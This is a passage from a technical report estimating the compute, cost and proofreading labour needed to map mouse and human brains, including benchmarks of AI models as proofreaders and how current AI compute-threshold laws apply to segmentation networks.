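The fly project stitched the tiles of each section together in a separate step, using ordinary processors. Its 14.4 million tiles need about 200,000 processor-hours. If the work grows in proportion to the number of tiles, the mouse volume's 95 million tiles would need about 1.3 million processor-hours. The software finds distinctive points that appear in two overlapping tiles and calculates how to line them up. *A scalable and modular automated pipeline for stitching of large electron microscopy* describes a petascale system that also uses this classical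 approach to align sections.

A project short of AI chips could thus align its images without neural networks, but it would probably need more proofreading later. Conventional methods rely on tissue stretching smoothly, so they do badly at cracks and folds, where neighbouring pixels have to move in opposite directions. Popovych and colleagues estimate that 3.31% of the tissue was misaligned in the original fly alignment and 0.06% in theirs, though part of the improvement came from repairs they made to the stitching. A misalignment can split a neuron in the reconstruction, and someone then has to find and rejoin the pieces.

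### Synapses, meshes and skeletons

Synapse detection takes roughly one more pass over the images. The MICrONS synapse network ran at the same resolution as the segmentation network, so if it was a U-Net of similar size, it needed another 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The software also has to identify which two cells each synapse connects, which another network can do by processing a small window around each synapse. With windows of 100,000 voxels and the same number of FLOP per voxel, 524 million synapses would add about 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

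The finished segmentation is a huge block of labels, which is awkward to inspect. Projects convert it into meshes, which represent each cell's surface as triangles, and skeletons, which are lines running along the middle of each branch. *Igneous* (2022) describes software that does both on ordinary processor cores. For a draft segmentation of the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, meshing took about 102,000 core-hours and the main stage of skeletonisation took at most 91,000. The main meshing stage ran on 5,600 cores, enough to finish in about 18 hours.

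The table gives estimates for the whole mouse volume. The figures for ordinary processors are upper limits, calculated as if every core ran at an assumed peak of 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s the whole time.

| Stage | Hardware | Time | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching | Ordinary processors | 1.3 million core-hours | under 2.4 × 10^20 |
| Alignment | T4 chips | 276,000 chip-hours | 6 × 10^20 |
| Segmentation (affinity network) | T4 chips | 98,000 chip-hours | 2.2 × 10^20 |
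| Synapse detection | T4 chips | 98,000 chip-hours | 2.2 × 10^20 |
| Meshes and skeletons | Ordinary processors | 193,000 core-hours | under 3.5 × 10^19 |

The three stages on T4 chips took about 10^21 FLOP in total, nearly five times as much as segmentation alone. If the team had segmented with flood-filling, which takes 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, alignment and synapse detection would have added only about 4%. The hundredfold difference between the two segmentation methods therefore shrinks to about twentyfold for the whole pipeline.

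A limit on AI chips would not cover stitching, meshing or skeletonization, or the watershed and agglomeration steps that follow an affinity network. A cap on total operations might, depending on which hardware it includes.

### What proofreading costs in labour

Expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting H01, the human-cortex sample, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. At that rate, correcting the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million work-years.

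The usual reference for the mouse is a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British foundation that funds health research. Schons cites its cost estimates for a brain of 70 million neurons: $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, or $100 to $300 per neuron. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the same estimates and puts alignment and segmentation at $400 million a year for two years. With that included, proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the total.

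The amount of labour needed is less clear. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* summarises it as about 100,000 person-years, while *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites the same report for 300,000 to a million. To match the dollar figures, a year of proofreading would have to cost a little over $20,000 under the higher range, or at least $70,000 under the lower estimate. Since 100,000 person-years is about three hours per neuron and a million is nearly 30, the estimates may differ in how completely each neuron is to be reconstructed.

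*NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimates that mapping a human brain would cost $20–59 trillion, based on the mouse budget scaled up by brain volume. The estimate falls to $9–26 trillion if proofreading costs are scaled by the number of neurons instead, because human neurons are more spread out. Volume is probably the better guide, since a neuron can have many errors along its branches. Both estimates are too high for anyone to map a human brain with today's amount of manual correction.

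Costs are already falling. Zanichelli and colleagues report a fivefold gain in efficiency on one type of neuron in the mouse hippocampus, which suggests that the axon of a typical large cortical neuron would cost about $80. At $80 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $5.6 billion.

### Specialised software

PATHFINDER, Google's system for joining fragments into plausible neurons, could save the most money. Its developers tested it on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex and report about a tenth as many errors as with the previous best method. They calculate that proofreaders could work up to 84 times as fast as assumed in earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading budget by 84 gives $83–250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

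That calculation depends on one dataset, made with IBEAM-mSEM, which gives unusually good images. Zanichelli and colleagues say the result still has to be confirmed on other datasets and kinds of microscopy. The factor of 84 also comes from a comparison with an earlier estimate, not from timing two teams of proofreaders. Even with that reduction, a human brain would still take 1.8 million work-years of proofreading (300 billion hours divided by 84). In April 2026, Januszewski and Rieger still described checking by human experts as the most time-consuming step.

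In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) took on a narrower task, judging whether two fragments should be joined at a proposed place. They trained a convolutional network on 40,000 such decisions that proofreaders had made while correcting a reconstruction of a male fly's nervous system. In a test on 20,000 other decisions, about 20% of the proposed joins were correct. The network found 90% of the correct joins, and about 90% of the joins it selected were correct. Given 1,000 proposals, a proofreader would therefore review only about 200 and find 180 of the 200 correct joins. The claim that Autoproof delivers 90% of the value at 80% lower cost is based on this result.

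Huang and colleagues then ran the network unsupervised on about a million loose fragments that nobody had time to examine. It attached 200,000 of them, with an expected error rate below 3%. The same work would have taken a person four years at 200 fragments a day. These attachments raised the share of synapses with both partners identified by 1.3 percentage points. However, Autoproof only repairs splits, and false merges generally take people longer to fix.

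The paper also gives this fly's image volume as 160 teravoxels, slightly more than the range assumed earlier, so a full flood-filling pass would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Autoproof itself needs little computing. Its network takes in a cube 130 voxels wide, or 2.2 million voxels. If it needs as much computing per voxel as an affinity network, one decision takes 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP, and ten million decisions would take 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP.

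*NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes software that works from the meshes of neurons and doesn't examine the images. It turns each mesh into a simplified graph and applies hand-written rules about what a neuron should look like.

Protein barcodes, by contrast, add the extra information to the tissue itself. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, tested them on 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a hundredth of a cubic millimetre. Using the barcodes during segmentation made the error-free stretches of neuron four times as long as with a single colour. Joining fragments with matching barcodes then doubled that length.

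Matching barcodes means comparing a couple of dozen numbers per fragment, so this kind of proofreading takes almost no computing. The voxels were also large, at 35 × 35 × 80 nm, so a given volume contains 38 times fewer of them than at 8 × 8 × 40 nm. But the eightfold gain applies only to neurons that took up the barcodes. Only 80% of the cells examined had a unique barcode, and the reconstruction can fuse two neurons that share one. Payne, a developer of the method, predicts that it could cut the cost of a mouse connectome 100-fold in five years, but this is a target.

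### General-purpose models as proofreaders

A general-purpose model that accepts images could, in principle, proofread without any special training. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing several OpenAI and Anthropic models pictures of fragments from the fly and mouse reconstructions, viewed from the front, side and top. The best model at choosing which of two candidate fragments, if either, continued a broken neuron was o4-mini, which was right 83% of the time for the fly and 79% for the mouse. The models did worse when they had to accept or reject a single candidate, and they generally struggled to spot false merges.

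Those models are now old. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), a larger test, provides 716,485 expert decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. A single specialised network trained on them reached human-level accuracy on both kinds of error.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares general models with small specialist networks on part of this dataset. The models received the microscope images themselves, with the fragments tinted. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50. The two closed models received four solved examples with each question. The other three were trained on several thousand decisions about mouse and fly tissue, but none about human tissue.

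| Model | Mouse splits | Mouse merges | Fly splits | Fly merges | Human splits | Human merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.1 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 67.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 66.4 | 61.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 83.4 | 85.2 | 74.5 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
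| ConvNeXt-Tiny, specialist | 94.9 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 79.7 | 85.4 | 66.9 |

Neither closed model is accurate enough to replace a proofreader on these tasks, although later models may well do better. Fine-tuning matters far more than size here. After fine-tuning, two open models with about 10 billion parameters each easily beat both closed models, but on mouse tissue they only roughly matched a specialist network that costs less to run.

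The case for general models is stronger when the tissue is unfamiliar. The fine-tuned Gemma model beat the specialist by about 10 points on false merges in both human and zebrafish tissue. This could matter for reconstructing a human brain, because people have proofread little human tissue. The complete ConnectomeBench2 test set has only 60 merge-error decisions from human tissue, so the human result may depend on few cases.

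### How much computing a general model would use

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. A language model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, where a token is a piece of text or image and the active parameters are those the model uses for that token. Suppose a model has 10^11 active parameters and reads 2,000 tokens to decide whether two fragments belong together:

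2 × 10^11 × 2,000 = 4 × 10^14 FLOP per decision

An H100 at 40% utilisation does this in one second. With 100 decisions for each of 86 billion neurons, the total is

4 × 10^14 × 100 × 8.6 × 10^10 ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

or about 270,000 years on one H100.

At 8 × 8 × 40 nm, a human brain has about 5.5 billion voxels per neuron. Segmenting them would take 3.8 × 10^15 FLOP with an affinity network and 3.8 × 10^17 with flood-filling. A hundred proofreading decisions by the general model take 4 × 10^16 FLOP, about ten times as much as the affinity network and a tenth as much as flood-filling. A project that chose an affinity network to save computing could therefore spend most of its operations on proofreading.

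The most uncertain number is the 100 decisions. Bae and colleagues count just over a million edits to the mouse volume, and Payne and colleagues report about 1,500 thoroughly traced neurons. That is roughly 700 edits per neuron, or somewhat fewer, since some edits were to other cells. If only one proposal in five is correct, as in the Autoproof data, finding 700 edits takes about 3,500 decisions. With a tenth as many errors, as PATHFINDER's developers report, it would take about 350. Asking each question several times multiplies the total. Brown and colleagues asked each split-error question ten times and took the most common answer. A model that reasons at length before answering would use many more than 2,000 tokens.

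Choosing a smaller model has an even larger effect. The specialised network in the next table is a ViT-B, a standard image network with about 86 million parameters. The estimate assumes four views of 196 tokens each.

| Proofreader | FLOP per decision | 100 decisions for each human neuron |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 10^11 active parameters | 4 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^27 |
| Open model, 1.2 × 10^10 parameters | 5 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^26 |
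| Convolutional network like Autoproof's | 1.5 × 10^12 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| ViT-B | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

On the complete ConnectomeBench2 test, a ViT-B scored 94.2% on splits and 91.1% on merges, within about a point of the fine-tuned open models. It would use roughly 3,000 times fewer operations than the large general model in the illustration. With enough labelled examples, a project has little reason to use a large model for every decision. It could use the ViT-B for most decisions and send only the doubtful ones to the large model. If 5% were doubtful, the total would fall to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

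Using the large model to check each of the 524 million synapses in the mouse volume once would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost a thousand times as much as segmenting the volume with an affinity network.

Relying on a general model would also bring its training compute into the project. Fine-tuning takes little. Even if the 12-billion-parameter model saw all 531,734 training examples in ConnectomeBench2 at 2,000 tokens each, this would take less than 10^20 FLOP. But somebody first has to train the model itself. On 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this size, that takes

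6 × 1.2 × 10^10 × 10^13 ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP

This is more than 100 times the highest estimate for training a segmentation network. A training cap could therefore allow every network made for brain mapping and still prohibit the general model that a project uses for proofreading. If the rules let people keep using models trained before the cap, the project could keep that model but might not get a better one. If the rules withdrew existing models too, the project would have to go back to specialist networks and human proofreaders.

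## Scaling the estimate to a whole mouse brain and a whole human brain

Multiplying a brain's voxels by the operations per voxel gives the compute needed to segment it once. The working values are 7 × 10^5 FLOP per voxel for an affinity network and 7 × 10^7 for a flood-filling network. A mouse brain has 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nm, so the affinity network needs

5 × 10^17 × 7 × 10^5 = 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP

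| Brain | Voxel size | Voxels | Affinity network (FLOP) | Flood-filling network (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 20 nm cubes | 6.3 × 10^16 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Mouse | 8 × 8 × 40 nm | 2.0 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Mouse | 10 nm cubes | 5.0 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Human | 20 nm cubes | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Human | 8 × 8 × 40 nm | 4.7 × 10^20 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^28 |
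| Human | 10 nm cubes | 1.2 × 10^21 | 8.4 × 10^26 | 8.4 × 10^28 |

The finished cortex projects ran their networks at a resolution of about 8 × 8 × 40 nm, so the middle row for each brain is the best guide to how much computing current methods would need. A human brain is 2,400 times as large as a mouse brain, but running an affinity network over a human brain would take only 24 times as many operations as running a flood-filling network over a mouse brain.

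Training adds little to these totals. The highest estimate for training one segmentation network, 5 × 10^21 FLOP, is under 4% of the affinity total for a mouse brain at 8 × 8 × 40 nm and about 0.0015% of the corresponding total for a human brain.

In the MICrONS mouse volume, alignment and synapse detection together took nearly four times as much computing as the affinity network. If the computing for those two stages grows in proportion to the amount of tissue, all three stages would take about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP for a mouse brain and 1.6 × 10^27 for a human brain. Proofreading with a large general-purpose model could add 3 × 10^27 FLOP for a human brain.

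### Chips, money and time

One H100 running at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, which costs about $17,500 at $2 per chip-hour. The affinity networks in the zebra finch test reached only 6% of their chips' peak speed, so the table shows them at both 40% and 6%. All figures are for one pass with voxels of 8 × 8 × 40 nm. Using 10 nm cubic voxels would multiply the figures by 2.6, and using 20 nm ones would divide them by 3.1.

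| Brain and method | Utilisation | H100-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, affinity | 40% | 11 | $190,000 |
| Mouse, affinity | 6% | 72 | $1.3 million |
| Mouse, flood-filling | 40% | 1,100 | $19 million |
| Human, affinity | 40% | 26,000 | $460 million |
| Human, affinity | 6% | 170,000 | $3 billion |
| Human, flood-filling | 40% | 2.6 million | $46 billion |

Even the 6% rows may be optimistic. Wu's group paid 11 cents per billion voxels to run a U-Net on T4 chips. At that price, a mouse brain would cost $21 million and a human brain $52 billion. An H100 offers about 22 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar as those T4s did, but a network limited mainly by memory speed benefits little from faster arithmetic. The H100 reads its memory only about ten times as fast as a T4. If memory speed were the only limit, the affinity network would need about 700 H100-years for a mouse and 1.7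 million for a human, costing $12 million and $30 billion. The operation count is the same in all these cases, so it is a much firmer estimate than the cost.

Collins and colleagues consider the speed of tracing a whole mammalian brain "an open question", even for a supercomputing centre dedicated to the task. They expect to need both specialised hardware and new tracing software. The operation count alone doesn't determine the speed, because some of the slowest steps involve little arithmetic. In the zebra finch test, watershed and agglomeration took 100 ordinary processors 7.7 hours. Scaling that by volume gives about 57,000 processor-years for a mouse brain and 140 million for a human brain. A million processors would need more than a century for the human brain, so these steps would first have to become far more efficient. The software would also have to turn affinities into fragments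 as it ran, because saving all of a human brain's affinities would take 5.6 zettabytes.

Sheridan and colleagues argue that developers should minimise the total time a connectome takes, including both computing and manual tracing. By that standard, flood-filling could be worth its price for a mouse brain. It costs at most $19 million more than an affinity network in the table, while proofreading would cost $83–250 million even with the savings that PATHFINDER's developers expect. Flood-filling would pay for itself if its fewer false merges cut the cost of proofreading by 23% at the low end of that range, or by 8% at the high end.

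For a human brain, the difference is about $45 billion. After the same savings, proofreading would still take 1.8 million work-years and cost about $126 billion at $70,000 a year, so flood-filling would have to eliminate more than a third of that work to make up the difference. Software that corrects errors afterwards may be a cheaper way to save labour. Collins and colleagues cite an estimate that running one such program, RoboEM, costs 400 times less than paying people for equally accurate annotation.

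### Where the 226-year estimate comes from

Sheridan and colleagues calculate that flood-filling a mouse brain would take about 226 years on 1,000 graphics processors, or 7.1 × 10^12 chip-seconds. If each chip performed 10^13 FLOP/s, about the peak of a P100, the total would be 7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the table's figure for 10 nm voxels and five times its figure for 8 × 8 × 40 nm voxels.

Scaling the zebra finch test up by volume gives almost exactly the published 226 years. Flood-filling a region of about 775,000 cubic micrometres took 3.1 hours on 1,000 P100s, and a mouse brain is roughly 650,000 times as large. The estimate therefore appears to assume the zebra finch voxel size, 9 × 9 × 20 nm, which would give a mouse brain 3.1 × 10^17 voxels.

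Scaling up the operations recorded in that test gives 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the 7 × 10^25 above because the chips ran at about 64% of their peak. The working value of 7 × 10^7 FLOP per voxel gives 2.2 × 10^25, about half as much. The zebra finch test showed the same discrepancy, so the 226-year estimate is not independent evidence for the totals in the table, but it confirms that flood-filling a mouse brain at fine resolution takes a few times 10^25 FLOP.

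The single affinity network with shape descriptors ran for 2.6 hours on 60 chips. By the same scaling, it would take about 11,500 chip-years to process a whole mouse brain, or 11.5 years on 1,000 chips of that type, and would use 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Newer hardware shortens both times. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would perform the 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in under four years if the program can use the chip's specialised units for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. On the H100's ordinary 32-bit units, which peak at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, the job would take 34 years at the utilisation of the original test. Processing coarse images before fine ones could cut any of these times about fivefold.

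### An estimate for the human brain that is too low

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, cited earlier for the 3.5 hours that experts spent correcting each neuron in H01, gives a much lower figure for the human brain, 10^24 FLOP. The calculation is in an appendix that the essay's author credits to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It assumes 10^21 voxels at 10 nm and 10^3 FLOP per voxel for an affinity network. The table above gives 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP for the same resolution and method, about 840 times as much.

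A factor of 1.2 comes from rounding down the number of voxels, and the other factor, 700, comes from the operations per voxel. The appendix assumes 10^5 FLOP per voxel for flood-filling, which is also 700 times below the working value. The ratio between the two methods, taken from Sheridan and colleagues, is about right, but both per-voxel figures are far too small, and the appendix doesn't explain where they come from.

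A single convolution layer is enough to show the problem. With 3 × 3 × 3 filters and only 12 channels in and out, it costs

27 × 12 × 12 × 2 = 7,776 FLOP per voxel

This is already almost eight times what the appendix allows for the whole affinity network. A total of 10^3 FLOP would be enough for one layer with four channels, while a typical segmentation network has more than ten layers, many with 32 or more channels. The totals Januszewski and colleagues reported in 2016 are within a factor of three of the working values for both methods.

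Measured speeds also rule out the lower figure, 10^3 FLOP per voxel, for existing networks. The T4 in Wu's test processed 880,000 voxels per second. At 10^3 FLOP per voxel, it would have performed only 8.8 × 10^8 FLOP/s, about 0.01% of its peak. Waiting for memory can leave much of a chip's capacity unused, but it is very unlikely to leave about 99.99% unused.

Running an ordinary affinity network on coarser images could reduce the average to 10^3 FLOP per original 10 nm voxel. But the coarser voxels would have to be cubes almost 90 nm on a side, which is wider than the thinnest axons, at about 50 nm.

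The appendix also contains an arithmetic error. It assumes that an H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, which implies full utilisation, and gives a range of 30 to 300 H100-years depending on the method. The low end is consistent with its affinity total, which comes to about 33 H100-years, but its flood-filling total of 10^26 FLOP comes to about 3,300. At the appendix's price of $2 per chip-hour, 3,300 H100-years would cost $58 million, while the top of its stated range is $5 million.

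With the working values and 40% utilisation, one pass over a human brain at 10 nm takes 67,000 H100-years and costs $1.2 billion with an affinity network, or 6.7 million H100-years and $117 billion with flood-filling. The appendix concludes that segmentation would cost little compared with the microscopes, even if its estimates were off by a factor of ten. But it estimates that the microscope components for a one-year scan would cost $0.8–1.6 billion, which is about the cost of segmentation with the cheaper method alone. The essay's main argument, that emulation will arrive too late to matter for the transition to advanced AI, doesn't depend on this calculation.

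### Which inputs matter most

The correction moves the human total from below 10^25 FLOP to well above it. This matters for regulation because the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a threshold, though for training compute. One affinity pass over a human brain at 8 × 8 × 40 nm takes 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects that total, and the last column gives the value of each input that would bring it down to 10^25 FLOP with the others unchanged.

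| Input | Values tried | Human total (FLOP) | Value needed for 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Affinity or flood-filling | 3.3 × 10^26 or 3.3 × 10^28 | A method using 2 × 10^4 FLOP per voxel |
| Affinity network design | 4 × 10^5 to 2 × 10^6 FLOP per voxel | 1.9 × 10^26 to 9.4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^4 FLOP per voxel |
| Voxel size | 20 nm to 10 nm cubes | 1.1 × 10^26 to 8.4 × 10^26 | 44 nm cubes |
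| Complete runs | One to three | 3.3 × 10^26 to 9.8 × 10^26 | Impossible, since one run is too many |
| Future efficiency | No saving to a tenfold saving | 3.3 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 | A 33-fold saving |

The choice of method changes the estimate most, by a factor of 100. Flood-filling's compute would have to fall 3,300-fold to reach 10^25 FLOP for a human brain. Even the affinity design in the table that uses the least compute, which has no overlap between patches, exceeds 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 19.

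Using 10 nm cubes instead of 20 nm ones multiplies the total by eight. Some evidence suggests that voxels slightly larger than those of the cortex projects can work. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* describes a whole brain that a team imaged at 14 × 14 × 25 nm and segmented with flood-filling networks. The team checked its results against other microscope images and reconstructed a network of 208 neurons involved in processing visual motion. At that voxel size, a human brain would take 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP with an affinity network, about half as much as at 8 × 8 × 40 nm. A larval zebrafish brain is tiny, though, and the software would have far more chances to make an error when tracing an axon across a human brain.

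Expansion microscopy can raise the total. Tavakoli and colleagues used it to image a piece of mouse hippocampus at an effective voxel size of 9.7 × 9.7 × 13 nm. Processing a human brain at that resolution with an affinity network would take 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP, twice as much as in the starting case.

Protein barcodes might allow much larger voxels. E11 Bio's images of barcoded mouse tissue had voxels of 35 × 35 × 80 nm, slightly larger in volume than the 44 nm cubes that would bring the total down to 10^25 FLOP. With E11 Bio's voxels, an affinity network would need about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to process a human brain. No other published voxel size considered here gets below 10^25 FLOP with an otherwise ordinary network. Voxels this large would be useful for a whole brain only if nearly every neuron carried a distinctive barcode, and so far many don't.

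Planners can easily overlook additional runs. Imaging a human brain would take years, and better networks would probably appear before it was finished. Segmenting the whole brain again with an affinity network would add 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A trial on a thousandth of the brain would add only 0.1% of that, so it is worth testing a network thoroughly on a sample before running it on the whole volume.

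Future efficiency is the hardest input to predict. Cutting computation 33-fold through smaller layers alone would mean reducing the number of channels from 32 to five or six, since the operation count grows with the square of the number of channels. A network that small might well be too inaccurate. Lower-precision arithmetic and faster chips would reduce the time and cost but not the number of operations, so they wouldn't help a project stay under a limit that counts FLOP.

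Flood-filling has more waste to remove. Larger steps, a separate branch for the image and coarse-to-fine processing might together reduce its computing to about 2 × 10^6 FLOP per voxel, if their savings multiply. A human brain would then take about 10^27 FLOP, only three times what today's affinity networks would need. Januszewski and colleagues also suggested shrinking the image inside the network, as a U-Net does, and letting the network learn where to move its window and at what scale. It could then spend less time on easy stretches of a neuron. They didn't estimate how much computing these changes would save.

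Several moderate savings could together bring an affinity network's total for a human brain close to 10^25 FLOP. With 20 nm cubes, no overlap between patches and a fivefold saving from coarse-to-fine processing, it would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. But coarse-to-fine processing probably saves less when the finest images are already fairly coarse, and without overlap the network would make more errors at the edges of patches. Alignment and synapse detection would also add to the total.

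A project could instead map only part of a human brain. At 8 × 8 × 40 nm, 10^25 FLOP is enough for an affinity network to segment about 37 cubic centimetres of tissue, or 3% of a human brain. That is over 70 times the volume of a mouse brain. Segmenting a whole mouse brain with an affinity network takes less than 10^25 FLOP at every resolution in the first table. With flood-filling, a single full pass over the mouse brain takes less than 10^25 FLOP only at 20 nm, but coarse-to-fine processing would reduce the total at 10 nm to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

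## Testing the pipeline against laws in force

Segmenting a brain of any size does not exceed any compute threshold now in force in the European Union or the United States. Those thresholds count only the operations used to train general-purpose models. The law is less clear when someone uses the finished map to train a model of the brain, or adapts a general-purpose model for proofreading.

Four questions decide whether a law applies to a brain-mapping project:

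1. Does it regulate a model, the developer who trains the model, or a cluster of chips?
2. Which operations count?
3. How high is the threshold?
4. Does the definition of a regulated model include a network that only labels images?

The last question matters most, because a network outside the definition stays outside it however much training it receives.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it regulates | Threshold | Segmentation network |
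|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP as a guideline; 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| US order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Models with advanced hacking abilities | A classified test, with no compute figure | Not covered |
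| US order of October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Models and clusters | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological sequence data; 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Not covered, though a very large cluster was |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a test for this. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A segmentation network meets neither condition. The highest estimate for training one is 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold, and it outputs labels or probabilities.

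Even a much larger training run would not bring a brain-mapping network within the definition. The Commission gives examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP that fall outside it because they can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess, modelling weather, sharpening images or filling in damaged parts of images. Several brain-mapping networks do similar work. Google's fly project used one to generate substitutes for missing slices, and self-supervised pretraining teaches a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. Pretraining a billion-parameter network on a whole mouse brain would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the threshold, but the network would still be no more general than the Commission's examples.

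The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, applies only to general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model above it matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but lowering it would not cover a segmentation network, because such a network is not general-purpose.

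A project that trains many networks doesn't have to add up the computing used for all of them. The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pretraining run, which may follow smaller experimental runs, and counts the developer's later changes as part of the same model. Networks trained separately from scratch therefore most naturally count as separate models. Even if the runs were added together, a search with 100 full training runs of the LICONN network would total 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below 10^23.

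Article 2(6) of the Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Commission changed the 10^23 figure after a public consultation, partly because its examples of models below that level came from academic groups and non-profits that had trained them only for research. It considered such models unrepresentative of those the Act should regulate.

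The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and their examples are close enough to brain mapping that a different result seems unlikely.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates companies that train very large models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes it as the first US state law to regulate developers of "frontier" foundation models directly. Its threshold is 10^26 training operations, 20,000 times the highest estimate for training a segmentation network.

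The model must also be a foundation model, which the statute defines as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A network trained on microscope images to trace neurons meets none of these conditions in any ordinary sense.

SB 53 also has a revenue test, which affects only how much a frontier developer must do. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Developers above it must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Those below it must produce a lighter transparency report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

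Under SB 53, a university with revenue of more than $500 million does not become a frontier developer by tracing neurons. Google has duties under the law if it trains a frontier model, such as a large language model, but those duties don't cover its flood-filling networks.

The legislature knew that this approach leaves out smaller projects. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A future law could lower the threshold, but it still wouldn't cover segmentation networks unless legislators also changed the definition of a foundation model.

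New York's RAISE Act will give the same result when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a company can't avoid it simply by training elsewhere. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes two tiers of duties, with the heavier tier for large frontier developers.

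The original RAISE Act also required that the computing cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's rule on which models the law covers. Dropping the cost test does not affect brain mapping. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, while 5 × 10^21 FLOP costs about $7,000.

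Both states count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't get under the threshold by switching to the integer arithmetic that many AI chips support.

### Federal rules in 2026

Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The three main bills on frontier AI were still proposals on 4 December. The existing federal rules come from the president.

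The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, has no compute threshold. It directs officials to develop a classified test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A segmentation network has no hacking ability to test, so the order would not cover it even if the scheme were compulsory.

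On 29 September the president signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and the administration announced an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented this as working with the companies instead of regulating them.

Enforcement may be stricter than that suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A laboratory whose networks have about a million parameters is hardly a frontier developer, so these measures probably don't cover segmentation either.

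### The revoked order of 2023

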